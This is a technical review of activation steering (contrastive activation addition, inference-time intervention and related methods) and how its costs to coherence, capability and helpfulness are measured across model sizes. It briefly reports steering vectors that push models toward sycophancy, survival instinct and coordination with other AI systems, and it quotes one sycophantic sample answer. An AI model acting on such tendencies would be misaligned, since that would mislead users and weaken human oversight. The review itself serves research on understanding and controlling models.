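# Capability and coherence costs of activation steering at different model scales

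## What steering vectors do and how their costs are measured

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering the numbers it computes internally while it produces text. It requires no retraining and no change to the user's prompt. In the most common version, a researcher finds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that is associated with a behaviour such as flattering the user or refusing requests, and adds it to the model's internal state at one point in the calculation. The model then shows more of the behaviour, or less of it if the researcher subtracts the vector. Steering can also garble the text, make the model get more exam questions wrong, or make it give answers that contain nothing useful. Whether larger models are damaged less than smaller ones depends on how researchers measure the damage and what they hold equal between the models.

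### Inside a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. These probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "7B" model has about 7 billion.

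Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes afresh for each text. Each token starts as a long list of numbers (a vector), which passes through a stack of layers that each revise it. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in much of the steering research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads, 32 per layer in this model, add information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" stands for. A multi-layer perceptron then processes each token's list separately.

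*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that both kinds of component take the current list, compute something from it, and add the result back. This running list is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. Since components only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the starting list plus everything earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats it as a communication channel shared by all the layers. Steering works because when a researcher adds a vector to the stream, every later layer takes it in along with the rest. It can also do damage, because the same few thousand numbers encode the grammar of the sentence, the facts the answer needs, and the context of the conversation.

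### Computing and adding the vector

The basic operation is one line of arithmetic:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

The activation and the vector are lists of numbers of equal length, and steering adds them element by element. A positive strength pushes the model towards the behaviour, a negative strength pushes it away, and a strength of zero leaves it unchanged. The vector is the same for every prompt, and Braun (2025) describes it as a bias added to the residual stream in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

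The working assumption behind steering vectors is that models represent many concepts, such as flattery, as directions in the space of possible activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how next-token prediction could produce such directions. A model predicts better if it can distinguish a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge from one about the Brooklyn Bridge, so training favours activations that differ between the two along some dimension. To find such a dimension for a behaviour, one can run the model on texts that differ in that behaviour and subtract one set of activations from the other.

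Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. When they added that vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

One pair of texts differs in all sorts of accidental ways, though, and the accidents end up in the vector. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averages over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of a two-option question printed twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. One question asks whether the model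 consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the options are to consent or not. The researchers record the residual stream at the answer letter, and then:

vector = average over all pairs of (activation with the matching answer − activation with the opposite answer)

When the model later generates text, they add this vector, multiplied by the strength, at every token after the user's prompt. Other methods intervene elsewhere. For instance, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises inference-time intervention (ITI) as shifting the outputs of selected attention heads in a direction that separates true from false answers. Every method requires choosing the layer (or the heads) and the strength, usually by trying many settings.

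### Measuring the damage

Steering can have three kinds of cost. Coherence cost is a loss of fluency or logical consistency in the model's text. Capability cost is a loss of accuracy on tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour. Helpfulness cost is a loss of useful content, as when a model declines to answer a question it could have answered. Any of these can occur without the others, and no single measure covers all three.

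The measures of coherence that take the least compute use the model's own probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next in a passage of ordinary text, and perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a cross-entropy of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. If steering raises the cross-entropy by 0.1, perplexity rises by about 10.5%. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) tracks the change in cross-entropy as steering strength increases, while Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures perplexity on passages from Wikipedia.

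The choice of test text affects the measured perplexity. A vector for weddings, for example, makes sentences about weddings more probable, so perplexity can improve on a text close to that topic. Some researchers instead use a separate model to score how probable the steered model's writing is, but dull, repetitive text does well on that test because repetition is easy to predict. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* that chat models are no longer meant to continue raw web text, so their perplexity on it means little. They instead measure the probability that the steered model assigns to the unsteered model's answers. This method counts every departure from those answers as harm, including the change that the steering was meant to produce.

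KL divergence has the same weakness because it measures only how much the predictions change. It compares the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities on the same prompt by summing p × log(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a token. Identical predictions give zero. The measure needs no reference text, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless synonym from a mistake. Raj measures it on prompts about behaviours other than the steered one, which excludes most of the intended change.

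The alternative is to have the output read and scored, usually by another language model, called the judge. Hao and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate answers for grammatical and semantic consistency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score fluency as 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means the text has at most minor issues. This scale is too coarse to register a slight decline, and a fluent but false answer still scores 2. A judge may also disagree with human readers. Raj used one for open-ended answers and notes that nobody checked its scores against human ones.

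Researchers mostly measure capability cost with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. They score it in two ways. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer is right. Panickssery and colleagues instead took ten questions from each subject, cut them down to two options, and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Suppose steering lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.60 on every question. The average probability falls sharply, but accuracy stays at 100% because the model still prefers the right answer each time. A small drop in probability can also flip many answers at once if the model was nearly undecided on those questions. Both scores require the model to produce only a letter, so it can do well even if it cannot finish a paragraph. MMLU also doesn't cover every skill that steering might harm, so Raj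 separately tests school-level arithmetic word problems.

Helpfulness is the hardest of the three to measure. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, has a score called True\*Info, which multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) is among the works that use it. The score includes informativeness because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A model with 90% truthful and 50% informative answers scores 45%, below one with 60% and 90%, which scores 54%. The score can stay the same while one rate rises and the other falls, so the two rates need to be reported separately. Outside TruthfulQA, judges rate open-ended answers, but their ratings don't always measure helpfulness. Yang and colleagues rate whether the answer addresses the instruction, again from 0 to 2, and an answer can do that and still be useless.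 Panickssery and colleagues' ratings from 1 to 10 measure how much of the steered behaviour an answer shows, so a high rating is evidence that the steering worked but doesn't indicate whether the answer was good.

### Tolerant at what strength?

Researchers can compare how well a small model and a large one tolerate steering at equal raw strength, equal relative strength or equal effect. For equal raw strength, they use the same steering strength in the formula for both models. For equal relative strength, they match the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation it is added to, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For equal effect, they raise the strength in each model until its behaviour has changed by the same amount, then compare the costs at that point.

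An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Let the steering vector have length 10 in both models, and let typical activations have length 50 in the small model and 100 in the large one. At strength 2 the added vector has length 20, so the relative strength is 0.4 in the small model and 0.2 in the large. Say that the small model now flatters its users in 70% of answers, up from 40%, and has lost 4 points on MMLU. The large model has gone from 40% to 50% and lost 1 point. Further experiments fill in the rest:

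| Comparison | MMLU loss, small model | MMLU loss, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Same raw strength (2) | 4 points | 1 point |
| Same relative strength (0.4) | 4 points, at strength 2 | 4 points, at strength 4 |
| Same change in behaviour (30 points more flattery) | 4 points, at strength 2 | 8 points, at strength 6 |

Increasing flattery by 30 points degrades the large model twice as much as the small one. At equal raw strength, the large model degrades only a quarter as much, but it is also steered less strongly in relative terms, and its behaviour barely changes.

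Real activations do differ in length this much. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that their length grows exponentially with depth and follows different patterns even within one family of models. In a model with 2 billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives typical lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so a vector of fixed length is two and a half times as large relative to the activations at layer 22. Steering vectors also vary in length. Some researchers add the raw difference of averages and others rescale it first, so "strength 2" in one paper may not be comparable to "strength 2" in another. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, compared raw vectors across five sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. The vectors were 0.12 to 0.27 times as long as the activations, with no clear relation to model size.

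Relative strength removes that problem, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) even scales the added vector to each token's own activation. But as Wu and colleagues concede, equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal effect. An added vector changes an activation's angle as well as its length, and two models may respond quite differently to the same relative strength.

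The equal-effect comparison is the one that matters to someone who steers models to change their behaviour, but it is also the hardest to make. It requires a common scale for the behaviour of both models. A model that already refuses 90% of requests cannot refuse 30 points more, and a rise from 40% to 70% may not be equivalent to one from 65% to 95%. Some models never reach the target at any steering strength that leaves them able to write. Yang and colleagues avoid choosing a single target by plotting cost against effect over a range of strengths. Raj instead fixes a permitted loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three benchmarks and looks for the largest change in behaviour within that limit.

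### What else differs between a small and a large model

Developers rarely release two models that differ only in size. An older small model and a newer large one also differ in training data and methods. Models released together are safer to compare, but Wu and colleagues point out that even the Qwen3 sizes come from separate training runs, so a trend across them does not isolate the effect of parameter count. Because large models need more memory, researchers often run them with their parameters rounded to fewer digits. Wu and colleagues did this for models with 24 billion parameters or more, and ran one model both ways to check whether the rounding mattered.

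Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, also affects the results. A vector against refusal may be less effective on a model trained heavily to refuse dangerous requests, whatever the model's size. In comparisons that mix raw models with chat models, this difference will appear as noise or, worse, as a false trend with size.

The choice of layer alone can produce a difference between small and large models. Yang and colleagues steer both of their models at layer 20 because the developers of several methods had used that layer. The smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 layers and the larger, Gemma 2 9B, has 42, so layer 20 is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. Steering at the same fraction of depth does not solve the problem either, because the layers that respond best sit at different fractions in different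 models, even among the four models of similar size that Raj tested. The fairest procedure is probably to search for the best layer in each model separately, using data excluded from the final test.

Differences in baseline score are the easiest confound to overlook when comparing models of different sizes. If a large model starts at 80% on MMLU, a small one starts at 40%, and steering lowers both by 5 points, the large model has lost about 6% of its starting score and the small one 12.5%. Guessing among four options already yields 25%, so the small model has lost a third of its margin over guessing, and the large model one eleventh. A model that starts at 27% is only 2 points above guessing, so it will look robust on this test even if steering has badly damaged it.

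## Truthfulness against helpfulness in inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention (ITI) in a 2023 paper of that name. They suspected that a language model can repeat a popular falsehood even when its activations contain evidence that the statement is false. To make models answer truthfully more often, ITI pushes some of those activations towards the values they take on true answers. On LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, ITI raised the share of truthful answers by more than half, but it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and increased the share of answers that contained no information. Several teams have since measured these side effects independently when using ITI as a baseline for their own methods, though most of their measurements come from models of the same size.

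### From a probe to a push

Inference-time intervention (ITI) changes the outputs of attention heads before they reach the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and each outputs 128 numbers per token. The first step is to find the heads whose outputs differ most reliably between true and false answers.

The data come from TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions each have a list of true answers and a list of false ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, count 5,882 pairs of a question and an answer. The researchers run the model on each pair and record what every head outputs at the last token. For each head they then train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the head's output whether the answer was true:

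probability that the answer is true = sigmoid(θ · head output)

Here θ is a list of 128 weights. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the sigmoid function maps that sum to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights on four fifths of the training data and measure the probe's accuracy on the rest. They rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the top K. For LLaMA-7B they chose K = 48, a little under 5% of the heads.

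Li and colleagues could use the probe's weights as the steering direction, but they got better results from the mass-mean direction, which is the head's average output on true answers minus its average output on false ones. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) reran both versions on LLaMA-7B in *Truth Forest*. True\*Info was 29.6% without steering, 34.1% with the probe weights and 42.1% with the mass-mean direction.

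At every token the model generates, each selected head then gets the same shift:

new head output = old head output + α × σ × direction

The direction has length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, so a head whose outputs vary more moves further. With the published setting of α = 15, a head with σ = 0.2 moves by 3 units and one with σ = 0.05 moves by 0.75. Fifteen standard deviations is far outside a head's usual range, but the method shifts only 48 of the 1,024 heads.

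### Costs on LLaMA-7B

Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info from 30.5% to 43.5%, but cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48. Perplexity therefore rose 38%, from about 8.7 to 11.9, which is a substantial loss of coherence, at least on this measure.

MMLU accuracy, by contrast, rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. This gain does not show that ITI preserves capability in general, because ITI trains its direction on a task close to picking out correct answers, and LLaMA-7B started only about 11 points above guessing. MMLU is a stricter test for CAA, which mostly targets behaviours that have little to do with right answers. Wang and colleagues transferred their own variant of ITI from TruthfulQA to MMLU and saw a smaller gain, from 35.0% to 36.9%.

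Choosing α involves a tradeoff between truthfulness and informativeness. As Li and colleagues raised α, True\*Info rose and then fell, with the fall caused by a growing share of "I have no comment" answers. A model that always gave that reply would be 100% truthful but score zero on True\*Info, because none of its answers would be informative.

Too strong a push can also make a model worse at telling true answers from false ones. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ITI on Llama 2 7B Chat with TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, where the model scores a point if it gives the true answer a higher probability than every false one. The unsteered model scored 28.5%. ITI raised the score to 30.5% at strength 1 and 35.2% at strength 10, but the score fell to 26.1% at strength 20 and 21.9% at strength 30. A model can't decline to comment on this test, so evasive answers don't explain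 the drop.

ITI's score also fell as Zhan and colleagues shifted more heads, from 33.9% with 30 heads to 25.2% with 100 and 17.8% with all 1,024.

### Recovering informativeness from the combined score

Dividing True\*Info by the rate of truthful answers gives the rate of informative ones. For steered LLaMA-7B, that is 43.5 / 49.1, or 88.6%. Li and colleagues also steered Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants that other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B. Each table cell gives the percentage before and after steering.

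| Model (all 7B) | Truthful | True\*Info | Informative (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 96.5 → 88.6 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 99.4 → 97.7 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 92.6 → 83.5 |

The division is valid only if the score is a product of two averages. If the score were instead the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, the result would describe only the truthful answers. Chen and colleagues, who closely follow Li and colleagues' evaluation, define the score as a product. Zhan and colleagues publish both rates alongside the score, and it matches their product. Rounding in the published numbers can shift the calculated rates by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to matter here.

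Alpaca and Vicuna have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining, and ITI made them more truthful by almost the same amount, 34 and 33 points respectively. But Vicuna lost 9 points of informativeness, while Alpaca lost fewer than 2. Post-training alone can therefore change the loss of helpfulness by a factor of five.

Some of the added truthfulness also comes from declining to answer. If all the uninformative answers were of the "no comment" kind, they would account for about 8 of LLaMA's 17.5 extra points of truthfulness and 9 of Vicuna's 33. The rest would come from answers that became true and were still informative.

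### Where the empty answers come from

The phrase "I have no comment" comes from the prompt. The version Chen and colleagues print, which resembles the one Li and colleagues used, instructs the model to give that reply unless it is completely certain of the answer. It also includes a worked example in which someone asks for the square root of a banana. Steering therefore only has to make the model more likely to give a reply that the prompt already offers, rather than teach it to decline.

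Truth Forest, by Chen and colleagues, modifies ITI. Li and colleagues had recorded head outputs at the end of complete answers, but an answer is still incomplete while the model is writing it. Truth Forest therefore cuts each answer off at a random point before recording. It also trains several probes per head, with orthogonal directions, and combines these into one direction, giving less weight to each later probe.

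The published answers of Llama 2 7B Chat before and after steering show that the steered model sometimes avoids a false answer by declining to answer. One category of trick questions describes an obscure person who shares a first name with someone famous. For example, one question asks about a political leader of Polish and Danzig German ancestry who rose in the 2010s and whose first name is Donald. The unsteered model wrongly answered Donald Trump, while the steered model replied that it had no comment.

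Of the 23 questions in this category, the unsteered model got 2 right and the steered model 16. But 12 of the steered model's answers were "I have no comment", against none before. In one of those 12 cases, the unsteered model had correctly identified Bernie Madoff from a description, and the steered model declined to answer. The benchmark counts that question as "remained correct". Among the 13 questions about advertising slogans, the number of such replies rose only from 6 to 7. Steering seems to suppress answers mostly where the model would otherwise have guessed, which is arguably where one would want it to, but the Madoff case shows that it can also suppress correct ones.

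Chen and colleagues tested five models, all with 7 billion parameters. The table again gives percentages before and after steering, except for cross-entropy.

| Model (all 7B) | Truthful | Informative (calculated) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 30.6 → 55.0 | 96.7 → 91.3 | 2.15 → 2.18 |
| Llama 2 | 40.8 → 74.5 | 91.9 → 75.2 | 2.07 → 2.19 |
| Alpaca | 40.8 → 77.6 | 99.8 → 90.9 | 2.51 → 2.74 |
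| Vicuna | 59.1 → 88.8 | 93.7 → 88.7 | 2.59 → 2.76 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 63.0 → 84.9 | 93.0 → 90.3 | 2.46 → 2.59 |

Inference-time intervention reduced coherence by almost the same amount in Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat, raising cross-entropy by 0.12 and 0.13, but it reduced helpfulness much more in Llama 2, where informativeness fell by 17 points, compared with 3 in Llama 2-Chat. Llama 2 also gained more truthfulness, 34 points against 22, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap in informativeness. Judged by cross-entropy alone, the two models would have seemed equally tolerant of the intervention.

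How researchers compute the steering direction can also change which 7B model loses more informativeness. Under ITI, Vicuna lost far more than Alpaca, but under Truth Forest, Alpaca lost 9 points and Vicuna lost 5.

### Lowering the cost without a larger model

Zhan and colleagues suspected that many of the heads ITI shifts are the wrong ones. ITI's probes are linear, so they can find a difference between true and false answers only if it lies along a single direction in the head's output. Their method, REAL, replaces the probe with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a head's output into a short sequence of codes and then tries to reconstruct the output from them. An extra training term pulls together the codes of answers with the same label and pushes apart the codes of true and false answers. They score each head by how well its codes distinguish true from false answers, then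 steer the 48 best heads, with more force on those that score higher.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, REAL selects 48 heads that barely overlap with ITI's. ITI lowered the share of truthful answers from 76.1% to 57.5% and raised informativeness slightly, from 22.7% to 25.8%, the reverse of its effect on LLaMA. The unsteered model had no comment when asked for the name of the villainous Gremlin, but under ITI it made up an answer. REAL raised both rates, truthfulness to 80.6% and informativeness to 39.8%. It also raised both on Llama 2 7B Chat, truthfulness from 33.3% to 77.6% and informativeness from 5.3% to 27.6%.

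Steering a model with 7 billion parameters therefore does not have to trade helpfulness for truthfulness. REAL also degraded less than ITI at high strengths. At strength 20, ITI had already fallen below the unsteered model on the multiple-choice test. REAL scored 38.1% at that strength when all its selected heads were pushed equally hard, and 42.8% when the push was adjusted to each head's score.

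Plain prompting does well too. When Chen and colleagues put a few solved TruthfulQA questions before each new one (few-shot prompting), the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were truthful rose from 33.3% to 47.5%, with informativeness almost unchanged at about 97%. ITI, given the same small set of examples, reached 45.0% truthful and 89% informative. Anthropic likewise found that honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

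### Reruns and judges

The measured loss of informativeness can vary widely between studies of the same model and method. Two teams reran ITI on LLaMA-7B, using the mass-mean direction and half of TruthfulQA as training data. Chen and colleagues' results imply that informativeness fell by 4 points, from 96.7% to 92.7%. Wang and colleagues, who searched for the best settings of each method separately, report results that imply a fall of about 18 points, from 96.3% to 78.5%. Truthfulness rose by about 14 or 15 points in both studies.

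Part of the difference may come from the model used to judge answers. The original scores came from GPT-3-type models fine-tuned to rate TruthfulQA answers. OpenAI later retired those models, so Wang and colleagues used a replacement based on OpenAI's davinci-002, and they warn that their scores are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as their judge.

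Chen and colleagues' figures imply that 93% of unsteered Llama 2 7B Chat's answers were informative, and Wang and colleagues' figures imply 79%. Zhan and colleagues report 5%. Differences in prompts and test questions may have contributed to this spread, but it is far larger than the change in informativeness from any steering method in this literature, so informativeness rates are worth comparing only within one paper.

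An automated judge can also overrate the truthfulness of steered text. Wang and colleagues asked ten human experts to check the judge's truthfulness scores. For unsteered LLaMA-7B, the humans rated 23.4% of answers truthful and the judge 24.0%. With steering, the humans rated 47.9% truthful and the judge 58.0%.

One row of Wang and colleagues' results also contains an error. For Mean-Centring, they list 29.0% truthful answers and a True\*Info of 31.6%, but True\*Info is the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate, so it can't exceed either. The error matters for their headline claim of a 34% improvement over the best competing method, which is Mean-Centring.

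### ITI beyond 7 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues make the most direct claim about model size, concluding that activation steering does not scale well beyond 7B parameters. Their method, ACT, groups the TruthfulQA questions by the kind of false answer they tend to elicit and trains separate probes for each group. It then weakens the steering whenever a probe indicates that an attention head's output already resembles that of a true answer. They report that, without few-shot prompting, larger models answered "I have no comment" more often under steering and became less informative. They say their conclusion agrees with results that Li and colleagues posted in ITI's code repository.

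The ACT paper reports results by model size only for ACT combined with few-shot prompting, a combination it introduced to reduce the problem. All four models are from the original LLaMA family. Each arrow goes from the score with few-shot prompting alone to the score with ACT added. The last column assumes the usual definition of True\*Info, the product of the True and Info scores.

| LLaMA size | Truthful | True\*Info | Informative (calculated) |
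|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 43.2 → 54.2 | 39.5 → 46.6 | 91.4 → 86.0 |
| 13B | 51.3 → 67.0 | 43.4 → 46.0 | 84.6 → 68.7 |
| 33B | 52.0 → 65.2 | 42.8 → 49.6 | 82.3 → 76.1 |
| 65B | 58.1 → 72.3 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 84.0 → 69.7 |

Wang and colleagues read this as success at every size, since both published scores rise in every row. The calculated column is less encouraging because informativeness fell by 5 points in the 7B model, 16 in the 13B, 6 in the 33B and 14 in the 65B. Truthfulness rose by 11 to 16 points in all four models, so these losses can be compared at roughly equal effect.

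If every uninformative answer counted as truthful, the share of answers that were both true and informative did not rise from about 36% at 13B and 42% at 65B, and the whole gain in truthfulness at those sizes would have come from declining to answer. Under the same assumption, the share rose from about 35% to 40% at 7B and from 34% to 41% at 33B. ACT did help the larger models somewhat, since their multiple-choice scores also rose, but by at most 4 points.

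These numbers don't support the idea that larger models lose less helpfulness. They also don't establish that larger models lose more, because the 33B model breaks the pattern and the reruns of ITI at 7B differed from each other by more than the four sizes do. If the prompt tells a model to decline unless it is certain, larger models may decline more often because they are more capable and follow that instruction more faithfully. The unsteered models fit this explanation, with informativeness of 91% at 7B and 82 to 85% at the larger sizes. If it is right, the steered 65B model is less helpful but not damaged, and a different prompt might recover much of the lost helpfulness.

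Other comparisons stop at 13B and focus more on ITI's benefit than its cost. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (Bayat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested ITI at five strengths on Llama 2 Chat and kept the best result for each test. On TruthfulQA, ITI added 4.8 points at 7B and 0.4 at 13B. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it added 0.7 points at 7B and 0.1 at 13B.

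Zhan and colleagues found something similar on the multiple-choice test: ITI raised the 7B chat model's score from 28.5% to 32.8% but barely changed the 13B model's, which went from 35.4% to 35.0%. The 13B model improved to 38.7% when the heads were chosen with REAL. The larger model starts higher on all these tests, so it has less to gain from steering, and a gain near zero doesn't justify even a little harm.

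ITI software is available for still larger models, but its effects on them have hardly been measured. Kenneth Li, who posts models as likenneth, released a 7B Llama 2 Chat with the ITI shift built into its parameters, and wrote that he had no graphics card big enough to do this for larger versions. A developer called jujipotle later released a 70B version. SourcePulse's *honest_llama by likenneth* dates the repository's replication on Llama 3 models, and its release of models with ITI built in, to August 2024. It notes that the built-in shift may not match the original method exactly. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a demonstration from its steering toolkit, still uses the original LLaMA-7B.

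The 70B model uses the same settings as the 7B model, 48 heads and α = 15, and was released without scores. The same settings don't steer both models equally, because Llama 2 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so 48 heads are less than 1% of its total, compared with nearly 5% for the 7B model. Llama 2 70B also uses grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share some of their internal computation. The 7B and 13B versions don't use it, and Zhan and colleagues suspect it causes ITI's failures on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. If the 70B model turned out to be as fluent and informative as before, the most likely reason might be that ITI had hardly steered it.

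## Benchmark and text-quality checks of contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one vector to the whole residual stream at a single layer, which makes it less targeted than ITI, which shifts a few dozen attention heads. Panickssery and colleagues introduced CAA in 2023, tested it on Llama 2 Chat at 7B and 13B, and concluded that it barely reduced the model's capabilities, but their check was small and used mild steering. Later researchers have tested CAA and similar methods on more tasks and found some substantial losses of capability or coherence, but mostly in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

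### How an answer letter carries a behaviour

Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction from the people in charge), survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and coordination with other AI systems. Each vector is an average over 290 to 1,000 pairs.

The two texts in a pair differ only in the final letter, so subtracting their activations removes most of what comes from the question's topic and wording. The result still includes a difference caused by the letters themselves, which cancels in the average if the answer showing the behaviour is A in about half the pairs and B in the rest.

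A single letter is informative because the 7B model usually justified that answer when the researchers let it continue past the letter. In one question, a Sikh user asks which of two statements the model agrees with more. The model wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree" after the letter for the sycophantic option, and wrote that there are many other spiritual paths after the other letter.

Activations for the two kinds of answer separate about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation appears suddenly at layer 10. To choose where to steer, the researchers tried every layer with multipliers of −1 and +1 and measured the effect on 50 new questions per behaviour. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7B model, while layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13B model. They also rescaled the seven vectors to a common length, so a multiplier of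 1 shifts the activations equally far for every behaviour at a given layer.

Panickssery and colleagues think that steering every token after the prompt limits how strongly one can steer the model before its text degrades, and they suggest steering only selected tokens.

### The original MMLU check

The researchers tested capability by steering the 13B model at layer 14, with multipliers of −1 and +1, on 570 questions in the two-option version of MMLU described earlier. The unsteered model scored 0.63. The table lists the steered scores alongside how much each vector changed the behaviour it targets, which was measured in a separate two-option test of the same model at layer 13.

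| Vector | MMLU, subtracted | MMLU, added | Behaviour, subtracted | Behaviour, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.61 | 0.62 | −2 points | +17 points |
| Corrigibility | 0.59 | 0.64 | −12 | +26 |
| Hallucination | 0.57 | 0.64 | −12 | +24 |
| Myopic reward | 0.61 | 0.65 | −5 | +17 |
| Survival instinct | 0.59 | 0.65 | −7 | +28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.64 | −7 | −3 |
| Refusal | 0.64 | 0.59 | −22 | +8 |

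Panickssery and colleagues interpret these scores as showing no significant effect, "with some variation", but the effect differed between adding and subtracting vectors. Adding a vector left the average at 0.63, while subtracting one lowered it to 0.60, with losses for six of the seven behaviours. The largest loss came from subtracting the hallucination vector, although one might have expected this to make the model more accurate. Guessing yields 0.50 on a two-option test, so subtracting that vector removed 6 of the 13 percentage points by which the model beat guessing.

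Larger behavioural changes also didn't always lower MMLU scores more. Subtracting the hallucination vector changed the behaviour half as much as adding it did, but only subtracting it lowered the score. All the vectors had the same length, so the direction of steering must matter too, unless the differences are noise.

### What 570 questions can detect

A score on 570 questions is an estimate of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar ones. The typical error of such an estimate is its standard error. For an accuracy p measured on n questions,

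standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 570, the standard error is √(0.24 / 570), or about 0.02, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points either side of the score. An average of probabilities can't have a larger standard error than this, because numbers between 0 and 1 with a given mean vary most when each is either 0 or 1.

If the steered and unsteered scores came from different questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.9 points, and only a change of nearly 6 points would be detectable. Panickssery and colleagues presumably used the same questions for both scores, which cancels much of the noise. If steering changed whether the model was right on 57 of the 570 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3 points, and a drop of 3 points would be detectable.

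Under the first assumption, only one of the 14 steered scores differs detectably from the baseline, and only barely. Under the second, five do, and all five are lower. The researchers published no error bars, so the data don't settle which assumption is right. The data rule out a collapse in MMLU performance at this steering strength, but not a loss of 2 or 3 points. Measuring one score to within 1 point would take about 9,200 questions.

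The other limitation is the format of the test, which adding questions would not fix. CAA steers only the tokens after the prompt, so the vector acts on very few tokens before the model outputs its answer letter. In a long answer, the vector acts on every token, and the model continues from its own steered text. If steering gave each token a 0.5% chance of sending the text off course, the model would still answer 99.5% of one-letter questions normally, but only 22% of its 300-token answers would stay on course to the end.

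A score based on only two letters can also be high when the model has become unlikely to write either of them. Some researchers, including Raj when measuring behaviour, divide the probability of the right letter by the combined probability of both. A model that gave 2% to the right letter, 1% to the wrong one and 97% to gibberish would score 0.67 on that measure, higher than unsteered Llama 2 13B Chat in the 2023 check.

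### Text quality in the 2023 experiments

Panickssery and colleagues did find that larger multipliers damaged longer text. When they first tried a wider range, both GPT-4 and human readers judged the open-ended answers to be worse at the larger multipliers. They then sensibly restricted the range to preserve quality, so their favourable results describe settings they had already screened for it. They gave no figures for how quickly quality fell outside that range.

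The printed examples of steered answers come from the 7B model at multipliers of −2 and +2, while the MMLU scores come from the 13B model at half that strength. The scores therefore don't measure how the steering in the examples affected the 7B model's capabilities. The examples are fluent, and the researchers also read many other steered answers and judged that steering had not harmed their quality.

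Two-option scores did not reliably predict whether steering worked in longer answers. Without steering, the 7B model's average probability of choosing the refusing option was 0.74. The refusal vector lowered it to 0.42 at a multiplier of −1 and raised it to 0.89 at +1. GPT-4's ratings of the model's open-ended answers, on a scale of 0 to 10, hardly changed, at 4.60 and 4.62 compared with 4.62 without steering. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the two-option score from 0.69 to 0.62 but raised the rating of open-ended answers from 0.58 to 1.26. Because the intended effects differed this much between formats, there is little reason to expect the side effects to match.

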